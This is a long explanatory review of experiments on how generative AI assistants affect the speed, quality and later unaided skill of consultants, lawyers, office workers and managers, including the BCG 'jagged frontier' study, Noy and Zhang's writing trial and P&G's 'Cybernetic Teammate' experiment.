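In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether an assistant could turn a generalist into something like a specialist. The participants were consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and most of them couldn't code. Each received two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction and were designed so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them by itself. The treatment group got ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group got 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow,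 a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and similar resources.

The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction, on a scale based on the performance of BCG's own data scientists. Both groups then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT users knew more. They compare the assistant to an exoskeleton, which helps people lift heavy loads only while they wear it. The ChatGPT users were also worse than the control group afterwards at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which is worrying for anyone who expects staff to supervise it.

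The study involved 986 consultants, but only 487 handed in work on the tasks, so the exact gains could be off if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. The comparison after the tasks is also between two ways of studying data science, so it would show no difference if both groups learned equally from their 90-minute tasks or if neither learned anything.

All these tests came soon after people had used AI, but a trial with patent lawyers lasted three months. Under the registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lawyers in the treatment group would get a specialised AI tool, with training, for their everyday work. At the start and end of the trial, all participants would draft parts of a patent, then criticise and correct two sample drafts. Expert raters would mark the work without knowing who had used AI. According to The Signal, a newsletter,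 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part.

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (October 2026) reports that AI improved the quality of both junior and senior lawyers' work. After 90 days, senior lawyers who had used it showed stronger judgement than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain in skill, but they had more strong scores and more weak scores than the junior control group. Brosch and colleagues add that AI had helped the juniors most while they were using it, although only the seniors did better without it afterwards.

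This is the most relevant trial for employers, because the lawyers used AI in their real jobs for long enough to form habits. But it is small. If the researchers kept to their planned two-to-one split, the control group had only about 44 lawyers, junior and senior combined, so the difference between juniors and seniors needs to be tested again. Google employees also helped run the trial, and according to the registered plan, one reason for the larger treatment group was that Google wanted to attract users to the product.

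### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers asked people to do without AI. In Argentina and Germany, participants answered questions about the task they had just finished, so those who had read a correct AI answer could reuse it. Liu and colleagues set new problems, and Wiles and colleagues asked technical questions that went beyond the consultants' own tasks, so earlier AI answers would have been much less useful. Shen and Tamkin's quiz only partly fits this explanation, because it covered concepts the programmers had used minutes earlier but required them to apply those concepts to unfamiliar code.

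The difficulty of the task also matters. Most of Shen and Tamkin's control group could finish the work unaided and learned something by struggling with it. Many of the German apprentices without AI couldn't submit a substantive answer on the hardest tasks, and half of the less educated Argentines working alone missed the root cause. People who are completely stuck may learn more from reading a good answer than from continuing to struggle.

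How participants were paid may partly explain these results. The Argentine participants could earn more by answering the follow-up questions well, so they had a reason to read what the assistant wrote. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same, however many problems they solved, and Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Participants in those studies lost no pay by delegating to the assistant. Many office workers are in a similar position, because their managers see the finished report and seldom ask how well they understood it.

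How people use AI also seems to matter, but most of the evidence compares people who chose different approaches. Trials that randomly assign different kinds of help are more informative, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48%, but the students then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 SD on most measures. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people get more practice when an assistant comments on their own attempts than when it gives them answers. As the review notes, even these trials randomise only the tool, not how much people think while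 using it.

The stage at which people start using AI may also affect how well they later work without it. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota in which one group used AI from the start and the other used it only for final editing. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used it early did better later, even without it. That result is evidence against a general claim that AI help makes people worse at working alone.

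Seniority could explain the split among the patent lawyers. A senior lawyer already knows what a sound patent looks like, and can treat each AI draft as one more example to criticise. A junior may not be able to tell a good draft from one that only looks good. If so, experience of the particular task matters, because general experience wasn't enough for Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Most of them had been coding for at least seven years, but at every level of experience those with the assistant scored lower on average than those without it.

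The delay before testing could change the results in either direction. The small Argentine gain might disappear within a week as people forget the burger restaurant, and the losses that Liu and colleagues found after ten minutes of AI use might disappear after a few more problems without it. Small losses might also build up in people who delegate every day. Only the patent trial followed people for months. Its junior lawyers, who are the most likely to still be learning the job, ended up better in some ways and worse in others than their peers without AI.

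## Office writing and fact-finding tasks

Pasting in an assistant's answer works well when the answer is good, but not when it contains mistakes that the user can't spot. In experiments on business writing, people with an assistant have usually worked faster and produced better work. But when employees of an industrial firm had to find information, those with an assistant finished sooner and did worse than those without one.

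### Professional writing in early 2023

The best-known writing experiment began in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, managers and human resources staff. Each did two tasks that resembled work in their occupation, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email.

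Everyone did the first task without help. Half then signed up for ChatGPT, which at the time ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor that hardly any of them went on to use, so that both groups had to open an account. Experienced professionals from the same occupations, three for each piece, graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Their grades agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44), so good business writing seems to be partly a matter of taste.

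On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the treatment group took about 11 minutes, or 40%, less. The average grade rose from about 3.8 to 4.5, or by 0.45 SD. These are the effects of having access to ChatGPT. About 80% of the treatment group used it, but so did 10% to 20% of the control group, so the effect of actually using it on grades is roughly 0.64 to 0.75 SD.

More people dropped out of the treatment group (11%) than the control group (6%). This probably matters little, because Noy and Zhang could compare each person's second grade with their first. They also required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, to see whether ChatGPT improved the writing when everyone worked for the same time. In this group, ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 SD, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

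People who had done badly on the first task gained the most from ChatGPT. Their grades rose by one to two points and they saved about ten minutes, while people who had done well kept their high grades and saved about as much time. The correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the treatment group. ChatGPT narrowed the gap in grades, but that doesn't mean the weaker writers got better at writing, because two people who both submit ChatGPT's text will get similar grades even if one writes much better than the other.

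### What editing added

In the treatment group, 33% of participants said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and most for two minutes or less. They typically changed a placeholder or moved a sentence. Unedited copying was even more common in the Argentine experiment.

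The editing didn't raise grades. People who stayed active for longer after pasting scored no higher than those who stopped at once. As in Argentina, they might have edited most when the draft was poor. But Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark some of ChatGPT's own answers, which the Argentine researchers didn't report doing. People using ChatGPT scored no higher on average than ChatGPT alone, so the experiment found augmentation but no synergy.

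ChatGPT still shifted people's time from rough drafting towards generating ideas and editing, according to the working-paper version of *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which had 444 participants. This is compatible with the small amount of editing in the published results, because ChatGPT did so much of the drafting that even a few minutes of editing could take up a larger share of a much shorter task.

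In the working paper, Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT mostly replaced workers' effort rather than complementing their skill. In the published version, they were more cautious about what this meant for jobs. The participants had contributed little, so an employer might be able to do without them, but they had also become much faster, which could make them more valuable. Noy and Zhang guessed that in the wider economy the gains would be somewhat smaller and people would contribute more, because real tasks often have vaguer goals and depend on knowledge of a particular company.

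Later experiments suggest that gains of this size were not limited to early 2023. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), AI raised grades on consulting, data analysis and management tasks by 18%, or 0.34 SD, and workers' basic earnings per minute by 81%. Workers earned a fixed amount for each acceptable answer, so a 45% cut in the time per task would have raised their earnings by roughly as much. However, the grade comparison excludes answers graded zero, so it would miss any increase in complete failures. The gains were much larger on tasks that an assistant could complete by producing text or analysis than on those that also required it to operate other tools.

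The gain on a simple piece of writing can be small. *Evaluation of Task Specific Productivity Improvements* (2024) describes a trial with 63 employees of Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company. Half could paste in text from the company's own virtual assistant, and the rest did the tasks by hand. The benefit varied widely between tasks and was 3.3% for writing an email. The researchers also worried that assistants would lead people to write longer emails and reports, which would take colleagues longer to read. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few participants, but there is clearly little time to save on a short email that someone already knows how to write.

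Another important limitation is that Noy and Zhang's tasks didn't require precise factual accuracy. They considered requiring it, but thought that asking people to look up one or two facts would feel artificial, and that checking every claim in a longer research task would cost too much. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about work in which a single wrong fact could spoil the answer.

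### Three tasks at an industrial firm

A more recent experiment did include such work. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) randomly assigned 128 knowledge workers (people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information) at a multinational industrial company to work with or without generative AI. The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* describes an experiment that appears to be the same one, which the university ran with Liebherr, a manufacturer of cranes and other machinery.

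The employees did three typical office tasks: finding information (knowledge acquisition), summarising content (knowledge packaging) and developing new ideas (knowledge creation). At a crane manufacturer, for example, an employee might find out which safety standard applies in a certain country, or condense a long technical report for a manager.

| Task | Time with AI | Average quality with AI | Differences in quality between people |
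|---|---|---|---|
| Finding knowledge | Shorter | Lower | Larger |
| Packaging knowledge | Shorter | Higher | Smaller |
| Creating knowledge | Shorter | Higher | Smaller |

AI helped the weaker performers most on tasks that involved packaging or creating knowledge, as it had in Noy and Zhang's experiment. It made people faster at finding knowledge but less accurate overall, and it widened the gaps in their performance. Klier interprets the results using the theory of task-technology fit, which holds that a tool improves performance only when its abilities match what the task requires.

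AI can lower average quality and widen the differences between workers, even when it helps most of them. Suppose ten employees working alone each find 7 out of 10 facts. With AI, seven of them find 8, but the other three accept a wrong answer early on, build on it and find only 3. The average drops from 7 to 6.5. A manager who saw only the finished reports might not be able to tell which three were unreliable.

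The lower quality could have come from errors in the AI's answers, or from people ending their search too soon because the first answer looked complete. A more accurate assistant would fix the errors but might make people even less inclined to keep looking.

The experiment was also fairly small. With 64 people in each group, a simple comparison would fail to detect a true difference of half a standard deviation about one time in five. The results are therefore better evidence that AI's effect varies between these tasks than of how much it varies. The project ended in July 2025, and newer assistants probably make fewer factual mistakes.

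The effect of AI assistance can vary widely between tasks, as an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland found. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people with AI did a task involving documents 34% faster and scored 17% higher for quality. On a task involving data, they scored 12% lower than the control group and saved no detectable time. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly the *jagged frontier*, a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with management consultants.

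### Why summaries are safer than searches

When an AI assistant writes a summary, it selects, orders and rewords facts from text the user has supplied, which language models do well. It can still leave out an important point or misstate a figure, but the user can check the summary against the source. Many different summaries would be acceptable, so a small flaw usually matters little. Reading a draft is also quicker than writing one, so the user still saves some time after checking it carefully.

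Generating ideas doesn't have a single correct answer either. If an assistant proposes ten ideas and four are silly, the user can usually spot and discard them. In KIT's *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, both the University of Ulm and its partner institute report signs that people using AI produced more similar work, a disadvantage that appears only when a firm compares the work of several people. For example, a firm that asks twenty employees for suggestions might get twenty good ones that are mostly the same.

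Mistakes are much harder to notice when people use an assistant to look up facts. Suppose an engineer asks for the highest wind speed at which a particular crane can operate safely. The assistant generates a likely answer from patterns in its training data and any documents it has retrieved. If it doesn't have the right figure, or has one for an older version of the crane, it may still give a precise number, worded as confidently as a correct one. The engineer asked because they didn't know the answer, so they may not be able to tell that the number is wrong.

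An ordinary search takes longer but gives the engineer more signs that a figure may be wrong. The engineer would see the date on the manual and the model number on its cover, and might come across a second source with a different figure. An assistant that condenses all this into one answer removes many of these clues. It can link to its sources, but the links help only if the engineer opens them.

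Checking also uses up time that the assistant saved. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find five facts by hand. An assistant supplies them in 3 minutes, but confirming them in a reliable source takes another 3 minutes each, so the total is 18 minutes and the saving is only 2. Someone who skips the checks saves 17 minutes but keeps any errors. Even a low error rate adds up over a longer document. If each fact has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten facts in a briefing are right is about 60% (0.95^10).

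Workers have noticed this trade-off. In HIIG's *Between time savings and additional effort* (2024), employees say that ChatGPT saves them time on research but gives them extra fact-checking to do. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. They rated it as particularly helpful for finding information, the task on which Klier measured a fall in quality. Users may still underestimate the problem, because they have no reason to lower their ratings for errors they never discover.

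Some experiments on finding information have had better results. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, by Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, describes two studies in which a total of 310 people had to find information and answer multiple-choice questions about it, or write marketing content. Those with Copilot were faster even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and quality, so the extra speed didn't come only from carelessness. But multiple-choice questions may make searching with an assistant safer than it would be in a real office, because a false answer that matches none of the options is easy to spot.

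Having the relevant material doesn't guarantee a good result either. The people doing the Irish data task presumably had the data in front of them, and AI still lowered their scores. Supplying the facts helps only if the assistant can process them reliably and the user can recognise a mistake.

The Argentine email task was much closer to summarising than to searching, because participants who doubted the assistant's diagnosis could check it against the report on the same page. The experiment's large gains are therefore good evidence that AI helps people write from supplied material, but poor evidence that it helps them find facts.

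### Employees and online recruits

Experiments with employees have some advantages over experiments with people recruited online. Employees know the vocabulary of their industry and may reject an implausible answer that an outsider would accept. They are also the people whose work an employer wants to improve.

The difference between these experiments and real work can be smaller than it sounds. Noy and Zhang's online recruits averaged about ten years in their occupations, and most said the tasks were realistic. Students are a more doubtful substitute for experienced workers. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), students used AI to teach themselves a technical subject and benefited on average, but the gains were very uneven. The researchers argue that learning unfamiliar material under time pressure closely resembles work in fields such as consulting and engineering. The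 tasks may be similar, but an experienced engineer has more knowledge than a student to help catch an assistant's mistakes.

Experiments remain artificial in many ways even when the participants are employees. In an ordinary week, Klier's participants could choose which tasks to give to AI, or ask a colleague who already knew the answer. A wrong fact might also lead to a customer's complaint. That risk should make people check more carefully than in an experiment, though a heavy workload may make them check less.

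Noy and Zhang contacted their participants again to ask about using ChatGPT in their real jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the former treatment group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. At two weeks, users rated its usefulness in their jobs at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it didn't know enough about their company or customers. Employers can now connect an assistant to their own documents, which turns some searches into the safer task of writing from supplied material, as long as the assistant retrieves the right document.

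## Consulting cases and strategic decisions

Managers and consultants must often decide which product to launch or which part of a business to invest in, using conflicting evidence. In the best-known experiment on this kind of work, consultants with AI developed better product plans, and developed them faster, than colleagues without it. But they were more than twice as likely as those colleagues to recommend the wrong choice on an investment case that the researchers had designed to mislead the AI.

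### Designing a shoe

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 and published it in *Organization Science* in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. All 758 participants worked for the consultancy BCG, as did three of the authors.

The researchers gave 385 consultants a product task and the other 373 an investment case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, to measure their existing skill. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

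In the product task, the consultants imagined that they worked for a shoe company and had to present a new product to their boss. They had 90 minutes for 18 subtasks. They started by listing ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport, then chose the best one, divided the market into segments, planned a focus group and wrote a press release. An executive at a large shoe company confirmed that the subtasks covered the usual process from idea to launch. Two people, either BCG staff or MBA students, marked each answer from 1 to 10.

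According to the published results in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without AI, worked about 25% faster and earned marks about 32% higher. They answered between 16 and 17 of the 18 subtasks, compared with about 15 for those without AI. Nobody could leave early, so the researchers measured speed by how long people took to reach the last question. AI users reached it about 21 minutes sooner.

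The 32% is hard to compare with percentages from other experiments because it depends on where the marking scale starts. A rise from 4 to 5.3 is an increase of about 32%. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same improvement would be a rise from 3 to 4.3, or about 43%.

As in Argentina, most people submitted text very close to what the assistant had written. The researchers measured how many characters each person had changed between GPT-4's nearest reply and the final answer. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the most common value was about 0.87, which a person could get by changing a few words. Those who copied more also tended to do better on the task. Some may have used several messages to improve a reply before pasting it.

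The consultants who had the introduction to prompting did slightly better on this task than those who had GPT-4 alone, and they copied more. But GPT-4 made the consultants' shoe ideas more alike.

Weaker consultants gained the most. People in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. Some of this levelling would probably have happened without AI, because each person's mark with GPT-4 is compared with their own mark on the first task. Some of the low scorers had done worse than usual on that task and would have improved anyway, while some of the high scorers had been lucky.

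### A case built to mislead the AI

The investment case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with people inside the company. They had up to an hour to write 500 to 750 words recommending a brand and suggesting ways to improve it.

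The researchers started from the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews. They wanted one that consultants would usually solve but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone pasted in the case's instructions, figures and interviews. This took several attempts because GPT-4 was better at such cases than they had expected. In the final version, the spreadsheet seems to contain everything a reader needs, but details in the interviews change what the figures mean and lead to a different brand.

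Suppose, for example, that the spreadsheet shows the women's brand growing fastest, but a store manager mentions that most of the growth came from a clearance sale that won't happen again. An analyst has to discount the brand's sales figures in light of that remark. Someone who only ranks the three growth rates will choose the wrong brand, even though the figures are accurate.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
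|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Across the two AI groups combined, access to GPT-4 made consultants about 19 percentage points less likely to get the case right. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 processed the obvious figures correctly but missed the information in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis.

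Most AI users still chose the right brand, so they can't all have accepted GPT-4's first answer. But as a group they did worse than people without AI, so there was no augmentation, let alone synergy.

The mistakes would also have been hard for a client to notice. Graders separately marked the quality of each recommendation, including its reasoning and suggestions, and gave AI users higher marks even when they had chosen the wrong brand to invest in.

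The group trained in prompting did worst, but the evidence that the training did harm is fairly weak. If it made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the two AI groups would appear about 8% of the time. The training may have made people trust GPT-4 more, which would have helped them on the shoe-design task but hurt them on this one. Even if it did no harm, the short lesson didn't protect them from a convincing mistake.

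The researchers also looked at how people who solved the case had used GPT-4. Some, whom they call centaurs, divided the work with GPT-4 and kept the parts they thought they could do better. Others, whom they call cyborgs, worked back and forth with GPT-4 throughout, sometimes starting a sentence and letting it write the rest. Because these descriptions cover only successful users, they don't show that either style would have helped the people who got the case wrong.

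The researchers searched for a case that GPT-4 would fail, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how often AI harms consulting work. It does show that AI can cause serious harm on a realistic case, even among skilled people doing something close to their normal job. The overall effect on a firm depends on what share of its cases are like this. If 1 in 20 had a trap like Kleding's, giving everyone GPT-4 would add about one wrong recommendation per hundred cases (0.05 × 0.19), which many firms might accept in return for faster and better work on the rest. If half of them did, it would add nearly one wrong recommendation per ten cases.

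The same caution applies to the shoe task, which the researchers chose because they expected GPT-4 to do it well. An experimenter can make an assistant look excellent or dangerous through the choice of task, so one task's result is a poor guide to a whole occupation.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the two tasks to lie on opposite sides of the *jagged frontier*, the uneven boundary of what AI does well. Both look like ordinary work for a consultant, but GPT-4 was good at planning a shoe launch and unreliable at choosing a brand.

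A jagged frontier makes it hard to decide which tasks to give the assistant, because a task's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. If the frontier were smooth, people could give the assistant everything below a certain level of difficulty and do the rest themselves. The quality of the assistant's writing doesn't help much either, since GPT-4 could explain a wrong choice as fluently as a right one. Experience with the tool may not solve the problem. In the later BCG experiment on data science, consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse afterwards at predicting which problems it could solve.

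The frontier also moves with each new model. The Kleding case was beyond GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, but it isn't a reliable guide to what AI can't do now. Newer models have beaten experienced people at forecasting which new ventures will succeed, according to NYU Stern.

The consultants' behaviour is likely to stay relevant longer than GPT-4's limits. They accepted a plausible analysis without checking it against all the evidence, and people could do the same with a better model that makes different mistakes. Improvement could even make this more common, because users have good reason to check everything from an assistant that is wrong one time in three, but many will stop checking if it is wrong one time in a hundred. They will make fewer bad decisions only if the errors become rarer faster than people become careless.

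### An assistant designed for strategy

The consultants in both tasks had an ordinary chatbot and had to decide for themselves how to approach the problem. A company could instead build an assistant around a particular method, hoping to make people reason more carefully. *Beyond Black Boxes*, published in the journal *Strategy Science*, describes a December 2024 test of this idea with 976 managers.

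The researchers designed an assistant called Aristotle, which follows a "theory-based" approach to strategy. A manager first states a theory of how a business will create value, as a chain of causes and effects, then tests and revises it. For a company that wants to reduce food waste, the theory might be that better forecasts will stop restaurants from buying too much, so they'll throw less away and make more money.

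The full version of Aristotle has ten specialised AI assistants, some of which help users estimate probabilities and test their assumptions. The experiment used a simpler version with three. One sorted the user's messages, one wrote theories, and one explained the method and gave advice. This version therefore helped managers write and revise a theory, but not test it.

The participants came from Prolific, lived in the United States or Britain, and had four years of management experience on average. They had to plan a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Everyone watched a three-minute video about the theory-based approach, wrote a theory of at least 250 words without AI, and estimated its chance of success. Each then revised the theory alone, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with the purpose-built assistant.

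Both assistants ran on GPT-4o and appeared in the same chat window under the name Aristotle, so any difference between their effects should come from their design rather than the model or the name. Two experts, who did not know which participants had used AI, scored all the theories before and after revision on novelty, feasibility, environmental and financial impact, and overall quality.

The table shows how much more each outcome rose with an assistant than it did for managers revising alone.

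| Outcome | Ordinary GPT-4o | Purpose-built assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, marked by experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Chance of success, estimated by experts | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Chance of success, estimated by the manager | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence in the theory (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |

Ordinary GPT-4o modestly improved the theories. The purpose-built assistant had no detectable effect on their quality on average, but it made managers more optimistic about them. Managers were already optimistic before they had any help, giving their startups an average 63% chance of success, and the control group raised its estimate by about 5 points from revising alone.

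*Beyond Black Boxes* presents these results as evidence that AI amplifies overconfidence. That is a fair description of the purpose-built assistant's effect but fits ordinary GPT-4o less well. Managers who used GPT-4o raised their estimates less than the experts did, so their extra optimism had some basis.

The purpose-built assistant may have helped one group, the 184 participants with at least ten years of management experience. It raised the experts' marks for their work by 0.42 points. The paper says this happened without inflating their confidence, but their confidence in their theories also rose by 0.39 points, more than in the sample as a whole.

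Among the 113 participants with doctorates, the assistant raised their own estimates of success by 8.4 points but did not clearly improve quality. About 64% of those using it sent only one message, compared with 34% of those using ordinary GPT-4o, and they more often asked it to do the whole task. Experienced managers who used it were more likely to ask for criticism or improvements.

The researchers conclude that an assistant's design has to suit both its users and the problem. That is sensible, but the evidence from these two groups is thin, because each of the three conditions had only about 60 experienced managers and 40 people with doctorates. The 0.42-point gain was only just statistically significant, and when researchers examine many outcomes in several groups, one or two will often be significant by chance. Ordinary GPT-4o also seemed to help the experienced managers, by 0.20 points,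 and the sample is too small to determine which assistant was better for them.

The overall comparison between the two assistants is more reliable, and it gives reason to doubt that a specialised tool will always beat a general one. The researchers deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using a fairly simple problem, online participants and a reduced version of the system. This could explain why Aristotle's benefits were difficult to detect, but GPT-4o produced a clear gain under the same conditions.

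The difference has at least two plausible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. An ordinary chatbot can respond freely to whatever a manager asks, while Aristotle sent every message to either its theory writer or its coach. The rubric also gave no separate marks for the causal reasoning that Aristotle was supposed to improve, which may have favoured the ordinary chatbot.

The chat records also suggest a practical problem. Participants in the two AI groups sent only about two messages each, and 39% of those who used the chat sent just one. An assistant meant to guide people through a method step by step can't do much in a single reply. Its designers would have to make people want to continue, or build the important questions into the first answer. They would also have to measure the quality of the decisions, because Aristotle would have looked like a success if judged by its users'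 confidence.

### Running a car company

The consultants and managers each submitted a recommendation and never found out whether it would have worked. In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a Harvard Business Review article reproduced in full in The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School describe a simulation in which decisions had consequences. Each player ran a car company for several simulated years.

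Between February and July 2024, 344 people played, including students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. The game used a simplified model of the American car market, based on real data about sales, prices and the economy. Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to make their company as valuable as possible without being fired by a virtual board, which judged them against a set of targets.

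GPT-4o then played the same game by itself. It designed attractive cars, controlled costs and responded well to changes in the market. It beat the best human players on almost every measure, but was fired by the board sooner than the top students were.

The researchers programmed sudden shocks into the game, including a market collapse like the one during the Covid-19 pandemic. Demand changed, prices fell and supply chains came under strain. The best students could adapt because they had avoided rigid contracts, kept little stock and expanded cautiously. After a run of good results, GPT-4o had kept pushing for growth and profit, which left its company exposed. The bank executives made the same mistake, and the board fired both them and GPT-4o sooner than it fired the students.

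Unlike the other experiments here, this one tested AI in place of people. No player had an assistant, so it gives no evidence about augmentation. The researchers didn't test their conclusion that AI's greatest strength is in helping human executives make decisions. A student with GPT-4o might have combined its skill at pricing with a more cautious plan, or might have followed its advice and suffered the same collapse.

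The comparison was also much smaller than the figure of 344 suggests, because the researchers compared GPT-4o with only the top two students and two executives. Choosing the best students after the game favours people who happened to make choices that suited its shocks, so the result doesn't show that students in general would outlast GPT-4o. The article doesn't report how many times GPT-4o played or any margins of error. Hamza Mudassir, a co-author, also founded the company that made the game, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). The article discloses that the company was working to provide similar simulations to businesses and governments.

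For these reasons, and because GPT-4o is now an old model, the game is weak evidence about whether AI or people make better chief executives. Its design is more useful than its score, because the game includes parts of management that a single written task leaves out.

### What a single round leaves out

In the Argentine experiment, a participant could earn full marks by suggesting that an experienced cook from the South branch spend two weeks training the new cooks at North. In a real restaurant, that might solve North's problem but slow South's kitchen. The manager would see the delays within days and could bring the cook back. A one-shot task doesn't test whether people notice that a plan is going wrong, so it can't show whether AI makes them better or worse at noticing.

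Feedback could make an assistant more or less valuable than it looks in a single round. Kleding's chief executive might invest in the wrong brand, see disappointing sales six months later and change course, which would limit the harm from the consultants' mistake. People might also learn which kinds of advice to distrust. But a manager who didn't understand the analysis may struggle to work out why the plan failed, and many investments are expensive to reverse.

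It is harder to learn from a decision's results when they are delayed. Suppose a car company signs a long contract for parts that saves it $10 million a year but commits it to buying a fixed quantity. After three years it is $30 million better off. In the fourth year demand collapses, and it has to spend $60 million on parts it can't use, leaving it $30 million worse off overall. A grader who read the original proposal would probably have liked it, and so would a board that looked at the first three years. An assistant that recommended such contracts would seem to be improving decisions until the fourth year.

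Surprises affect which plans look good. Spare cash, short contracts and a second supplier cost money and may look wasteful in a normal year, because they help only when something goes wrong. In the car game, a company had to survive the shock. A rubric can instead award marks for mentioning risks, and an AI-written paragraph about risk may earn those marks without changing the plan.

Games have their own weaknesses. A simulated year passes quickly, nobody loses a real job, and players may expect a disaster because games usually have one. Games can still reveal patterns over time that a single round would miss, including in teams that use AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Human brain vs AI* describes a 2024 study, co-authored by Yeun Joon Kim, in which teams did ten rounds of creative tasks. People working with AI produced innovative ideas at first but stopped improving, while teams without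 AI kept getting better. The researchers attribute this to the people working with AI not refining and developing their early ideas.

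## An assistant compared with a human colleague

In most of the experiments so far, people without the assistant had to work alone. In a real office they could ask a colleague, and firms give many tasks to teams. Two experiments have compared an AI partner with a human one. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, one employee with AI wrote product proposals about as good as those of two employees without it. In an online experiment on advertising, people with an AI partner each made more ads than people with a human partner, and the ads did about equally well on social media.

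### A day of product development

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran the P&G experiment between May and July 2024 and published it in *Organization Science* in June 2026 as *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The experiment covers 791 professionals. In their 2025 working paper they reported 776, apparently leaving out 15 people who didn't complete the final survey.

New products at P&G usually begin with a very small group that includes someone from research and development (R&D), who knows what the company can make, and someone from the commercial side, who knows what customers might buy. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair with one person from each side, and with or without AI. There were 154 people working alone without AI, 155 alone with it, 115 pairs without it and 126 pairs with it. Most people in pairs didn't know their partner, and the pairs worked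 together online.

During a one-day virtual workshop, participants worked on problems their own business units were trying to solve. One was how to persuade people who had never tried a certain type of product to use it regularly. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal, including the work and resources it would need. Participants had a reason to try because the best proposals from each of the four conditions would go to the business unit's leaders.

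The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshops. People with AI had an hour of training and a list of suggested prompts, which the others didn't get before the task. Only 38% of them used the suggested prompts, and the rest did equally well, but the training might have helped in other ways.

Twenty-two evaluators marked the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The researchers call them experts, but according to the 2025 working paper they were business and engineering students or recent graduates, not the P&G managers who decide what to develop. Each proposal received about three marks, which correlated at only about 0.2, compared with 0.44 in Noy and Zhang's experiment. This disagreement doesn't favour any group, but it makes small differences hard to detect. It also makes gains measured in standard deviations look smaller, because it adds to the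 spread of scores.

### One person with AI, or two without

In the table, zero is the average for people who worked alone without AI.

| Outcome | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone, with AI | Pair, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | +0.24 SD | +0.37 SD | +0.39 SD |
| Proposals in the top 10% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Change in positive emotions | 0 | +0.27 SD | +0.46 SD | +0.64 SD |

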